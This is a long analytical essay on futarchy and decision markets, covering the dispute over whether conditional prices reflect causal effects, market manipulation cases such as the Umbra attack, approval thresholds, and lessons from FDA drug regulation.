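The difficulty is the size of the payments. In a pool of 1,000, a proposal outside the top 5% would have a 1-in-100,000 chance of adoption, so the market would have to multiply any payment on it by 100,000. A trader who would normally risk $1 would need to be able to cover a loss of $100,000. If the draw selected a policy that everyone expected to fail, the country would also have to carry it out.

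### Do prices measure effects or correlations?

The best-known recent dispute about futarchy concerns a related problem. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, the blogger Dynomight argued in 2025 that decision markets have a "fundamental flaw" because their prices show what correlates with a policy, not necessarily what the policy causes. Hanson had already listed this problem as "decision selection bias" in *Conditional Markets*, a set of slides from 2002, and *Prediction Markets are Confounded* argued against futarchy on the same grounds in 2015.

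Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* describes a 2022 online market on a nuclear launch. Its prices implied an 18% chance of a launch if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine and 5.4% if it didn't. The gap could mean that a no-fly zone would be dangerous, or that only unusually aggressive leaders would declare one and those leaders would take other risks too.

Basing the decision on prices alone keeps the leaders' private knowledge out of it, but traders still have to think about what other traders know. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is either 20% or 60%, and a trader considers the two equally likely, so her own estimate is 40%. A contract pays $1 for heads, but the organizer will flip the coin only if the price settles above 50 cents, and will otherwise refund everyone. If she expects better-informed traders to arrive later, the contract is worth 60 cents to her,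 because she will get her money back if the chance of heads is 20%.

Hanson answers that this bias arises only when new information appears between the pricing and the decision. If prices at the moment of decision already reflect everything the decision depends on, the choice reveals nothing new. A trader also can't count on a refund if their own purchase would push a bad option into first place. Early prices in Bolton Bailey's two-coin experiment were badly wrong, but *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* quotes Dynomight acknowledging that prices were right by the time the market closed.

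Dynomight replied with a version in which the bias lasts until the end. The coins are the same, with a 60% chance of heads for coin A and 59% for coin B, but on any day the organizer is as likely to close the market without warning as to reveal coin B's type. If coin B is ahead until then, its contract is worth:

0.59 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59) ≈ 74 cents

Choosing coin B over coin A lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point here. But under the same formula, a coin with a 45% chance of heads would be priced at 62 cents, so the market could select it over a coin with a 60% chance. Hanson accepts that prices are biased in this version, but opening a new market before each possible decision date, as he proposes, would avoid the problem.

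Both sides accept that random decisions would correct the prices. Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. On 1 to 19, all bets are cancelled and the decision maker can use the prices freely. On a 20, the bets stand and a coin toss decides. *No, Futarchy Doesn't Have This EDT Flaw* defended futarchy with a similar scheme, in which most markets are cancelled and the rest are decided at random. Dynomight answered that he had already been proposing this. The scheme makes the wrong choice 2.5% of the time, and some of those choices would be policies that traders expect to do harm.

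In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson prefers to randomly reject about 5% of the changes that the market would otherwise adopt, since randomly skipping a good change does less harm than randomly making a bad one. He says this should give good estimates for rejection but could leave estimates for adoption biased. A reader asked whether the market would have to depend on the decision being random, and the objection seems right. If the market rejects half of all proposals anyway, fewer than 5% of rejections would be random, so the fail price would mostly reflect ordinary rejections. A separate fail market that counts only the random rejections would solve this.

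*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that randomization works only by breaking the link between prices and decisions, which either makes the market useless for decisions or lets the wealthy buy policies. The first claim seems too strong, since Chen and colleagues show that a decision maker can take its preferred option with a probability as close to 1 as it likes. The second is more convincing, because under Dynomight's die, someone who distorts a price loses money only one time in 20, which lowers their expected loss unless the stakes are 20 times as large.

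Dynomight is right that letting a market make the decision doesn't by itself turn prices into estimates of a policy's effect. Hanson is probably right that a short, well-announced decision window would remove most of the bias, but existing markets don't always have one. MetaDAO averages its prices over days, so a price from early in the period counts toward the decision even if important news arrives on the last afternoon. A short window wouldn't solve Othman and Sandholm's problem, because the expert in the solar example gains by lying even when no new information is coming.

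### Would people accept a random draw?

Researchers who have been through a funding lottery are fairly supportive of it. In *The Acceptability of Using a Lottery to Allocate Research Funding* (2020), Mengyao Liu and colleagues surveyed applicants for New Zealand's Explorer Grants. Of the 126 who replied, 63% considered the lottery acceptable for those grants and 25% didn't. Only 40% supported a lottery for other kinds of grant, and 37% opposed it. Winners were more supportive, and several respondents supported a lottery only if the remaining applications were truly equal.

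That condition is awkward for a quantilizer, which has to give the 50th-best proposal the same chance as the best. If traders expect one pension reform to gain 3 points and another to gain 1, the government would have to explain why it drew lots between them. The government could say that the larger gain is more likely to be an exploit, but it couldn't tell that reform's supporters what was wrong with their proposal, because the method assumes that nobody can identify the flaw.

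People can also object to randomization when they don't object to any of the options. In 16 studies with 5,873 participants, Michelle Meyer and colleagues found that many people approved of giving everyone either of two policies but disapproved of assigning the two at random to learn which was better (*Objecting to Experiments That Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*, 2019). Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn dispute how general this is. In their studies of corporate experiments, people disliked an experiment no more than they disliked its worst option.

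Lotteries are easier to defend when there isn't enough of something for everyone. In 2008 Oregon had room for about 10,000 more people in a public health insurance program, and about 90,000 signed up. The state drew names, which also let researchers measure the insurance's effects. But the applicants all wanted the same thing, whereas a draw between policies imposes the result on everyone, including people who liked every other option better.

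The draw also has to be random. When the United States drew birthdays for the military draft in December 1969, officials poorly mixed the capsules containing the dates, and men born late in the year were more likely to get early numbers. A government that controls the draw could rig it, so it would need a public method that its opponents can check.

Hanson's random rejections may be the easiest version to accept, because at worst they leave the law as it was. But supporters of a rejected policy would probably resubmit it the next month. The country would have to bar resubmission for a year or more, or the fail market would mostly be pricing a short delay.

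## How defaults and thresholds change manipulation and trading

People who badly want a policy adopted can try to raise its price instead of resubmitting it in the hope that it passes. A margin makes it more expensive to push through a bad policy this way, because the manipulators have to create a larger false gain. But it also makes a good policy cheaper to block, and it can drive away the traders who would trade against either kind of manipulation.

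### Forcing a bad policy through and blocking a good one

In an example from *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a proposer asks an organisation for $1 million to do consulting work it doesn't need. The organisation's token would be worth $0.98 if the proposal passed and $1.00 if it failed. Under a 2% hurdle, the proposer has to hold the pass price at $1.02, which means buying every token that anyone will sell at that price. Each purchase overpays by $0.04, so the attack stops being profitable once other traders sell:

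$1,000,000 / $0.04 = 25 million tokens

If they sell only 10 million tokens, the proposer overpays by $400,000 and still comes out $600,000 ahead. A 10% hurdle raises the overpayment to $0.12 a token. It would then be enough for them to sell 8.3 million tokens to deter the attack, and if they sold 10 million, the proposer would end up $200,000 worse off.

Suppose someone wants to block a policy that would raise the token's value by 5%. They have to shrink the gap between the prices by 3 percentage points if the hurdle is 2%, but by only 0.1 points if it is 4.9%.

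| Hurdle | Overpayment per token to force the bad policy | Selling that deters the attack | Shift needed to block the good policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.02 | 50 million tokens | 5 points |
| 2% | $0.04 | 25 million tokens | 3 points |
| 4.9% | $0.069 | 14.5 million tokens | 0.1 points |
| 10% | $0.12 | 8.3 million tokens | None, because it already fails |

A higher hurdle should also attract more sellers. Anyone who sells a pass token gives up their stake in the organisation if the proposal passes. Many holders would do that only for a good price, even if they thought the payment slightly wasteful. Some who would refuse $1.02 would accept $1.10. Letting people sell tokens they don't own would also add sellers, but they would lose money if the proposal turned out better than it looked.

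Proposers can exploit that fear by keeping details secret. In another example from the same analysis, an organisation considers paying $750,000 for a trading-support package with undisclosed partners and terms. The package is really worth only $150,000, but the proposer holds the pass price at $1.02. A sceptic thinks there is a 60% chance that the package is bad, which would make the token worth $0.994, and a 40% chance that the hidden terms are good, which would make it worth $1.08. If she sells a million tokens, her expected profit is:

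0.60 × $26,000 − 0.40 × $60,000 = −$8,400

So she doesn't sell, even though she thinks the proposal is probably bad. She expects the token to be worth about $1.028 on average, so she would sell if the hurdle were above 2.8%. MetaDAO's usual 3% hurdle would be just high enough to make her sell.

A high hurdle can also deter honest proposers. Suppose someone asks for $300,000 to arrange a partnership that would cost $180,000 to deliver. If the proposal passes and the proposer does nothing, the token is worth $0.99, so holding the price at $1.02 costs the proposer $0.03 for each token bought. If other traders sell fewer than 6 million tokens, holding the price is cheaper than doing the work, and the proposer can take the money and deliver nothing. A 5% hurdle would raise the loss to $0.06 a token and lower the limit to 3 million tokens. But if the finished work made the token worth only $1.02,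 even a proposer who delivered would lose $0.03 on every token bought at $1.05.

A margin is less useful against a proposer who gambles. Suppose a $600,000 marketing campaign has a 20% chance of including a major exchange, and traders will learn whether it does before trading closes. The campaign is worth $1.2 million with the exchange and $100,000 without it, so it loses $280,000 on average. If $300,000 is worth 1% of the token price, news that the exchange is included would raise the pass price to $1.02, which meets a 2% margin. A 3% margin would block this campaign, but not one worth $1.5 million with the exchange, which would still lose $220,000 on average. A higher margin could therefore encourage proposers to take bigger gambles. The calculation assumes the proposal passes only on good news, which probably overstates the effect.

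### Who pays for a failed attack

The cost of moving a price depends on whether the attack works, because the exchange cancels the trades in one of the two markets.

| Aim | Trade | If the proposal passes | If the proposal fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force it through | Buy in the pass market | The attacker has overpaid | The exchange cancels the trade |
| Force it through | Sell in the fail market | The exchange cancels the trade | The attacker has sold too cheaply |
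| Block it | Sell in the pass market | The attacker has sold too cheaply | The exchange cancels the trade |
| Block it | Buy in the fail market | The exchange cancels the trade | The attacker has overpaid |

Each side therefore has a method that costs nothing if it succeeds. In the consulting example, the proposer could leave the pass price at $0.98 and sell tokens to push the fail price down to $0.961. If the proposal passed, the exchange would cancel those sales and the proposer would collect the full $1 million. If it failed, the proposer would lose $0.039 on each token sold. A proposer who saw a 50% chance of success would give up only if other traders bought more than about 25 million tokens. For a proposer who saw a 90% chance, the threshold would be about 230 million. Raising the hurdle to 10% would cut that 230 million to about 82 million, so a margin helps against this method too.

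Blockers have the same advantage when they sell in the pass market. Under a 2% hurdle, selling 10 million tokens at $1.02 when they are worth $1.05 risks a loss of $300,000 if the policy passes anyway. Under a 4.9% hurdle, selling the same number at $1.049 risks only $10,000.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on which mistake is harder to undo. One theft can empty a treasury, but supporters of a blocked policy can propose it again. This favors a high hurdle for large payments to outsiders. For routine decisions, where a rival or an incumbent may want to stop any change, a high hurdle could easily do more harm than good.

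### Threats to make rejection worse

A status-quo default protects an organisation only if rejection really does leave things as they were. In *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a firm that supplies money for trading an organisation's token asks for a $500,000 renewal grant. Its services are worth $100,000. Traders price the token at $0.99 if the grant passes and $1.00 if it fails, so it should fail. The firm then threatens to withdraw if it doesn't get the grant, which lowers the fail price to $0.965. To meet a 2% hurdle, the pass price now has to be at least:

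$0.965 × 1.02 = $0.984

The grant passes at $0.99, and the firm doesn't need to buy any tokens. The prices are accurate, because the organisation would be worse off if the firm carried out its threat. The firm collects $400,000 more than its services are worth without having to do any damage.

A 3% hurdle would stop this threat, because the pass price would have to reach $0.994. To beat that hurdle, the firm would have to threaten enough damage to bring the fail price down to $0.961, or to $0.90 for a 10% hurdle. A margin therefore works like a promise to refuse small threats. If the firm isn't bluffing, keeping that promise leaves the organisation at $0.965 instead of $0.99.

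Hanson considers such attacks unlikely at the national level, because few people can noticeably damage a whole country. He could find only one case that came close even against a company. In 2002 an employee of the investment firm PaineWebber set off malicious code on about 1,000 company computers after betting $20,000 that the share price would fall. The code did $3 million of damage, but the price didn't fall. Hanson's argument is weaker for a small blockchain organisation that depends on one firm for much of its trading.

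A commenter on the 2026 analysis argued that traders would protect the organisation themselves. If it paid one such demand, traders would expect more, so they might mark the pass price down by 5–10% instead of 1–2%. At a pass price of $0.95, the grant would fail even with no hurdle. The author replied that the rule judges each proposal separately, so paying once doesn't commit the organisation to paying again, and accepted that fear of future demands could lower the pass price but said a large enough threat would still outweigh it.

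### Why few people study unlikely proposals

A higher margin makes adoption less likely, which reduces the expected reward for studying a proposal. If a proposal has a 5% chance of adoption, the exchange cancels trades in its pass market 95% of the time. Suppose a trader expects $2,000 of research to reveal a pricing error worth $20,000 to her if her trades stand. She expects to make $1,000 before research costs, so she doesn't do the research. She would break even if the chance of adoption were 10%.

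The margin can greatly change how much research is worth to traders. If traders expect the final predicted gain to average 1 point with a standard deviation of 1 point, the chance of adoption is 84% with no margin, 16% with a margin of 2 points and 2% with a margin of 3 points. The same research is worth about $16,800, $3,200 and $460 in those three cases. If the hurdle is based on the bid-ask spread, it also rises as traders leave, which further lowers the chance of adoption.

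This could cancel the protection a margin gives against attacks. In the consulting example, raising the hurdle from 2% to 10% cuts the selling needed to deter an attack by two-thirds. If the higher hurdle also drives away more than two-thirds of the potential sellers, the attack becomes easier.

Hanson mainly replies that influential markets can't stay thin, because speculators will bet against anyone who pushes the price. He adds that a hopeless-looking proposal costs little to support, and there is always some chance that others will join in before the deadline. Supporters can also try the idea on a small scale first, or use the same insight to bet on proposals that are more likely to pass.

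An attack improves the incentive to trade. Once someone pushes the pass price above the hurdle, adoption looks likely, so anyone who sells at the inflated price can expect the sale to stand. Hanson's reply is therefore more convincing for obvious attacks than for good proposals that nobody has studied, where speculators have no biased trader to bet against.

Existing markets are also too small to pay for much research. Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom* reports that decision markets governed $50.5 million across 22 blockchain organisations in October 2026. That averages about $2.3 million each, so a policy that raised the average organisation's value by 1% would be worth roughly $23,000. Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO* reports that in 2024 a MetaDAO founder estimated trading in each proposal market at between $100,000 and $500,000 and called this "still not ideal".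 MetaDAO was then considering an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy and sell, which Hanson had suggested. This would let people trade when nobody else was around, but whoever funded the program would bear its losses to better-informed traders.

### The attacks on Umbra and MetaDAO

On July 31, 2026, someone tried to take the treasury of Umbra, a privacy project that had raised money through MetaDAO. They submitted a proposal to send $1.57 million in a dollar-backed digital currency, effectively everything Umbra had, to their own wallet.

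According to Blockworks' *The Market Said No*, the attacker raised the pass price with a series of small purchases, then sold $103,600 in the fail market, which pushed the fail price down to $0.26. At around 18:40 UTC, another trader sold $86,000 in the pass market. Another 67 trades over eight minutes took the pass price back below the fail price, and the attacker stopped soon afterwards. The proposal failed with the pass price 17% below the fail price. Trading totalled about $358,000 across 237 trades.

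The attacker put in around $135,000 and got nothing from the treasury. The loss was probably smaller than that, because the purchases in the pass market became void when the proposal failed. The sales in the fail market stood, so the people who bought those cheap tokens profited. A trader who had also sold in the pass market would have made money whichever way the decision went.

Blockworks contrasts this with a July 2026 attack on BonkDAO, which made decisions by vote. The attacker bought about $4.4 million of the organisation's tokens, enough to meet a 1% quorum, approved their own proposal while few others voted, and took an estimated $20 million. Other token holders had little to gain by voting, whereas Umbra's traders could earn money by resisting.

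The Umbra case is good evidence that traders will respond when a proposal is plainly theft. It does little to support using a margin, because the proposal would have failed without one. It also doesn't show what would happen if someone proposed a slightly overpriced contract, which fewer people would recognize as harmful.

An earlier attempt on MetaDAO itself was less blatant. In 2024 Ben Hawkins proposed to buy $50,000 of its tokens below the market price. A MetaDAO founder told Solana Compass that Hawkins spent $250,000 trying to move the markets, much of it on pass tokens at up to twice the current price. Other traders kept selling to him, and the proposal failed.

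The founder explained that anyone who sold at double the price could buy back later and double their holdings, but this could happen only if the proposal passed. When it failed, the sellers lost their expected profit and Hawkins' purchases became void. The sellers risked little, which helps explain why they resisted, but Hawkins also probably lost far less than $250,000. The founder had an obvious interest in presenting the episode as a success for the system.

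### Experiments with manipulators

*Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) compared laboratory markets with and without manipulators. Eight traders bet on which of three states was true. Half the traders could rule out one false state, and the rest could rule out the other. Four managers then saw the prices and voted for one of three policies or the status quo. The right policy paid each manager 400 units, a wrong one cost them 400, and the status quo paid 100. In some rounds, two of the traders would earn 1,000 units if the managers chose a particular wrong policy.

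| Round | How often the highest price pointed to the truth | Average payoff from following it |
|---|---|---|
| No manipulators | Over 90% | Over 320 |
| Manipulators, and everyone knows | 75% | 200 |
| Manipulators, but others know only that there is a 50% chance of them | 68% | 144 |

In all three cases, the managers would have earned more by following the prices than by keeping the status quo, but they often didn't follow them. When they suspected manipulation but there was none, they gave up 37% of what the policy could have earned them. When there were manipulators, the managers earned less on average than if they had ignored the market and always chosen the status quo.

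Letting prices decide automatically would avoid the harm caused by mistrust, but it would adopt the wrong policy in a quarter to a third of the manipulated rounds. Manipulators narrowed the differences between the prices, so requiring a margin would probably have kept the status quo in some of those rounds, though Choo and colleagues didn't test this.

Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017), in *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, studied traders who had no stake in the decision itself. Participants knew how many black balls were in each of two urns and traded on the chance of drawing a black ball from each. The experimenters then drew from one urn and cancelled trades on the other. Participants manipulated the choice only when there was no second trader and the rule always, or nearly always, picked the higher-priced urn. A rule that sometimes picked the lower-priced urn led to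 more wrong decisions.

This suggests that the incentive to lie discussed in the last section may matter little once several informed people are trading. But the participants earned only about $2.50 each and, unlike the Umbra attacker, none of them stood to gain from a wrong decision.

Other experiments have had mixed results with traders who do have such a stake. Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter found in 2006 that traders paid to raise prices couldn't make them less accurate. In a 2013 experiment by Deck, Lin and Porter, manipulators made prices completely uninformative. Outside the laboratory, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) found that manipulated prices could last for 60 days, especially in markets with few traders and little volume. Small decision markets are more like those than like a busy election market.

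### How long a false price lasts

In *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026) simulated an election betting market in which some rich traders had a biased view of the result. These traders moved the price temporarily. How far they moved it depended on their share of the market's money and the size of their bias. The distortion was larger and lasted longer when other traders followed the price or were slow to change their minds.

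In the model, each trader mixes new information with an old belief. If the old belief gets a weight of 30%, an error in it shrinks to 9% of its original size after two rounds. At a weight of 90%, the error takes about seven rounds to halve.

When a decision depends on an average price, an attacker has to sustain a false price long enough to move the average. Suppose the market averages prices over 48 hours and an attacker creates a false gain of 10% for a worthless proposal. If traders correct it within six hours, the average gain is only 1.25%. The attacker would have to keep up the false price for more than 14 hours to meet a 3% hurdle, and for nearly 29 hours to meet a 6% hurdle. A margin and a long averaging period therefore strengthen each other, as long as honest traders don't need just as long to recognize a good proposal.

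A longer trading period may also help. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) models a contract that pays out if a price finishes above a fixed level. If the contract settles after one round of trading, the price is often so close to that level that one push decides the result. With more rounds, other trades move the price away from that level, and the chance that one push decides the result falls towards zero.

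A margin is a similar fixed level, but more trading wouldn't always move a decision market away from it. If a policy's true gain is 3% and the margin is also 3%, informed trading will bring the predicted gain closer to the margin, where a small price change could decide the outcome.

### A hard threshold or a gradual one

A gradual rule avoids having one point at which a tiny push changes everything. Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, show how manipulation depends on how sharply a decision responds to forecasts. In their example, a city asks experts how likely a flood is and spends more on barriers the higher their average forecast. Some experts have ties to construction firms, while others own property that the barriers would make less valuable. The city pays the experts for accuracy, but for at least some beliefs its spending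 will differ from what honest forecasts would produce. Leaving out constants and smaller factors:

error in spending ≥ (*γ* / *β*) × (*ℓ*² / *n*)

Here *γ* is the limit on the experts' combined outside interests, *β* is the city's budget for paying them, *n* is the number of experts and *ℓ* is how much spending rises with the average forecast. Doubling *ℓ* quadruples the error, because a given lie moves spending twice as far and the experts have twice as much to gain by lying.

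No finite budget can remove the problem entirely if the experts have their own stake in the decision. If a company bribes them instead, a large enough budget makes the bribes cost more than they are worth to the company, and halving *ℓ* cuts the necessary budget to about a quarter. Wüthrich and colleagues also design payments that bring the error close to its minimum by rewarding accuracy most where the decision is most sensitive. Adding experts also helps, but if the budget stays the same, each one has less reason to make an effort.

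The formula suggests that a hard threshold is risky for close decisions, because a threshold is like a slope that is infinitely steep at one point. But the formula is for a decision that changes smoothly, and the experts are forecasting a flood that doesn't depend on what the city builds.

Suppose a construction company would make $10 million from the full road charge and must spend $1 million for each tenth of a point it adds to the predicted gain. Under a hard threshold of 1 point, a proposal with a predicted gain of 0.8 is well worth manipulating, because the company can spend $2 million to get the full $10 million.

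Under a gradual rule, the charge could rise from zero at a predicted gain of 0 points to the full rate at 2 points. Each tenth of a point then adds 5% of the full charge, which is worth $500,000 to the company. An attack is never profitable, however close the original prices were.

If moving the price by a tenth of a point cost only $300,000, the attack would be profitable under both rules. The gradual rule would also make it profitable to push proposals between 1 and 2 points, which the hard threshold would adopt in full anyway. So a gradual rule is a good defense when prices are expensive to move, but in a thin market it may only give manipulators more decisions to influence.

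It also works only for policies that a country can adopt in part. A government can set a road charge at 40% of the full rate, but a partly built bridge is useless. For an all-or-nothing policy, the chance of adoption could rise gradually instead, though such a rule led to more wrong decisions in Teschner and colleagues' experiment.

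## What cautious approval costs: the example of drug regulation

A threshold high enough to stop manipulators will also stop some good policies, and decision markets are too new to show how much good is lost this way. Drug regulation has a much longer record. Since 1962, US law has kept new drugs off the market until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is satisfied that they are safe and effective.

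### The error with no known victims

A regulator can err by approving a drug that is harmful or useless, or by rejecting or delaying one that would have helped. The victims of a bad approval can usually be identified from their medical records, and they may have lawyers. When a patient dies while a good drug is awaiting approval, her death is attributed to her disease, and her family may never learn that the drug existed.

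Researchers can only estimate how many such patients there are. Although nobody can identify the individual deaths, Econlib cites an estimate by the pharmacologist William Wardell that more than 3,700 Americans may have died because they took sleeping pills less safe than nitrazepam, which Britain had five years before the United States.

This puts lopsided pressure on officials. FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt said in 1974 that he could find no case of a congressional committee investigating the agency's failure to approve a drug. According to a Cato Institute essay, policy experts gave an "exceedingly chilly" reception to early attempts to weigh both errors.

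With decision markets, too, nobody finds out what a rejected policy would have done, so the market's visible mistakes would include bad adoptions but no wrong rejections.

### After the 1962 amendments

Under the old law, a company could sell a new drug unless the FDA found within 180 days that the company hadn't shown it to be safe. The 1962 amendments removed the deadline, so a company couldn't sell a new drug until the FDA approved it. They also required the company to prove that the drug worked. Congress acted after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in Europe, although the FDA had kept it off the US market under the old law.

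Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (Wardell, 1973) found that from 1962 to 1971, nearly four times as many new drugs became available only in Britain as only in the United States. Of the drugs that reached both countries at different times, about twice as many reached Britain first as reached the United States first. People came to call this delay the drug lag.

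Having more drugs isn't necessarily better, so Wardell (1974), in *Therapeutic implications of the drug lag*, compared the medical results. Britain had more poisonings and side effects from new drugs, but these were a tiny part of all the harm that drugs did, and it clearly benefited from getting useful drugs sooner. He concluded that Britain had done better overall. But Britain also monitored drugs more closely once they were on sale, so his comparison is stronger evidence for fast approval combined with good monitoring than for fast approval alone.

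*The drug lag*, an update covering 1977 to 1987, found that the United States was still an average of 1.9 years behind Britain in introducing new drugs, and 5.1 years behind for respiratory drugs.

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to put a dollar value on the 1962 law. He fitted a model to the years 1948–62, using the size of the drug market to predict how many new drugs companies would introduce. The model predicted about 41 a year after 1962, and he attributed the whole shortfall from that number to the law. He then used sales data to estimate how much buyers valued new drugs beyond what they paid, and put the loss at $300–400 million a year.

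He weighed this against the money that people no longer wasted on useless drugs. He reasoned that if many of the older drugs had been useless, doctors would have stopped prescribing them with experience. But the drugs introduced in 1960–62 had an 8.3% market share both one year and four years after launch. He concluded that the waste had been trivial and that the law was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on the $5 billion that Americans spent on drugs each year.

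His figures include hospitals, which often left the choice of drugs to expert committees. One year after launch, the pre-1962 drugs had 5.6% of sales in their hospital markets, compared with 14.0% elsewhere. After four years their hospital share had risen to 11.8%, which suggests that the committees had been too slow.

There are several problems with his method:

- The model rests on 15 annual observations, and drug discovery might have slowed anyway. Peltzman's own comparison with Britain implies that the law cut new drugs by about 54%, while his model implies 66%.
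- Doctors often can't tell from experience whether a drug works, because many patients recover without it. When the FDA later reviewed drugs from before 1962, it found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. (That review included combination products, which Peltzman mostly left out.)
- In the American Medical Association ratings he used, the share of new drugs with doubtful value fell from 20% before the law to 10% after it, so the law may have screened out bad drugs better than he allowed.
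- His main estimate excludes drug safety, so it gives the law no credit for preventing another thalidomide.

The fall in new drugs was real, and the law probably caused much of it. I trust the 5–10% figure much less, because it depends on doctors being good judges of drugs that nobody had properly tested.

### Faster reviews and earlier access

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees in return for deciding on applications within set times. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the faster access saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons at about 56,000 years, which they called an extreme upper bound.

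A single drug may have done far more damage than that. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx from 1999 until 2004, when it withdrew the drug for raising the risk of heart attacks. David Graham, an FDA safety official, and his colleagues estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If 44% of those patients died and each lost about 16 years, the total loss was between 600,000 and 1 million years of life. The earlier, lower figure relied on voluntary reports to the FDA, and most side effects go unreported.

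Another FDA official disputed Graham's estimate, and Vioxx might well have passed a slower review too. Still, one rare error could outweigh the benefit of years of faster decisions, and a study that undercounts such errors will underestimate the risk of deciding faster.

Also in 1992, the FDA began to grant accelerated approval to drugs for serious diseases. A company can sell such a drug based on an early sign, such as shrinking tumors, but must run further trials to confirm that patients benefit. Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff reported in 2024 on 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs with more than five years of follow-up. Confirmatory trials had shown a clinical benefit in only 20.

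The other 26 approvals weren't necessarily mistakes, since some trials were unfinished and a gamble can be reasonable for a dying patient. But the FDA can be slow to correct an approval. A large trial of Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, failed to confirm a benefit in 2019, and the FDA withdrew its approval only in 2023. The FDA also often accepts early signs outside accelerated approval. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* reports that most adult cancer drug approvals over two decades were regular approvals for additional uses, based on such signs.

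### A different burden of proof for each disease

By convention, a trial should have at most a 2.5% chance of making a useless drug look effective. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated the limit that would do the least harm for each of 25 deadly diseases. It was 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer.

The reasoning is easiest to follow in an earlier version by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015). Let *c*₁ be the harm per patient from approving a useless drug with side effects, and *c*₂ the harm per patient from rejecting one that works. Approval does less expected harm than rejection when:

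P(works) × *c*₂ > P(useless) × *c*₁

which is the same as:

P(works) > *c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂)

When the untreated disease is more severe, *c*₂ is higher and the required probability is lower. Montazerhodjat and Lo set *c*₁ at 0.07 on a scale where death is 1, and used the average severity of each disease for *c*₂. A drug for pancreatic cancer, which has a severity of 0.71, needs only a 9% chance of working, while a drug for prostate cancer, which has a severity of 0.05, needs a 58% chance.

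To turn this into a trial result, let *z* be the drug's measured advantage over a placebo in standard errors, and *d* the advantage that a working drug should show on average. If the drug was equally likely to work or not before the trial, the odds that it works are now e^(*dz* − *d*²/2). The rule becomes:

approve if *z* > *d*/2 − ln(*c*₂/*c*₁) / *d*

For pancreatic cancer, *d* is 2.83 and the hurdle is about 0.6. A useless drug would pass that hurdle by luck about 28% of the time. For prostate cancer, *d* is 4.34 and the hurdle is 2.25. The conventional hurdle is 1.96 for both cancers.

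| Disease | Severity | Best error rate | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% | 1,373 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |

The best trial is also smaller for the worst diseases, because every extra patient delays a drug that might work. Manski is plainly right here that standard tests ignore how much harm each error does.

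The exact rates are less certain. Montazerhodjat and Lo assume that rejecting a working drug harms the patient by the whole burden of the disease, although many cancer drugs add only a few months of life. If the drug would relieve a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, the same formula and trial size give an error rate of 7.9%. The rates depend as much on the prior probability that the drug works. Raising it from 50% to 60% for a pancreatic cancer drug nearly doubles the best error rate, to 51.2%.

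FEE objects that the calculation treats the supply of drugs as fixed. Expensive trials discourage companies from developing drugs at all, so the formula understates the harm caution does. A high margin could similarly discourage people from working out proposals.

### One trial instead of two

The FDA usually asked for two successful trials, which is much stricter than the 2.5% rule. If the trials are independent, a useless drug passes both only once in 1,600 attempts. In February 2026, Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, and Prasad, who ran its center for biological products, announced that the agency would normally accept one good trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as results from a related disease (Prasad and Makary, 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*).

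The table compares the two standards for 1,000 drugs, assuming that half of them work and that each trial detects a working drug 90% of the time. It leaves out the confirmatory evidence.

| Standard | Working drugs approved | Working drugs rejected | Useless drugs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two trials | 405 | 95 | 0.3 |
| One trial | 450 | 50 | 12.5 |

Without the second trial, regulators approve 45 more working drugs and about 12 more useless ones. By Montazerhodjat and Lo's weights, dropping the trial is worthwhile for all 25 diseases. If only a tenth of the drugs worked, regulators would approve 9 more working drugs and 22 more useless ones, and dropping the trial would be worthwhile only for diseases with a severity above about 0.17. As with a decision market's margin, whether the second trial is worth requiring depends heavily on how good the average candidate is.

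The change was smaller in practice than it sounds. The law hasn't required two trials since 1997, according to Gibson Dunn's *One and Done*. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that from 2017 on, the most common number of studies behind an approval was one. The FDA also issued draft guidance in February 2026 on a "plausible mechanism" framework for individualized treatments, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a Plausible Mechanism Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026).

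Former FDA officials worried about how the agency had developed and announced the one-trial policy (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*). The policy's future may also depend on who runs the agency, and by December 2026 Sara Brenner was acting commissioner again (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*).

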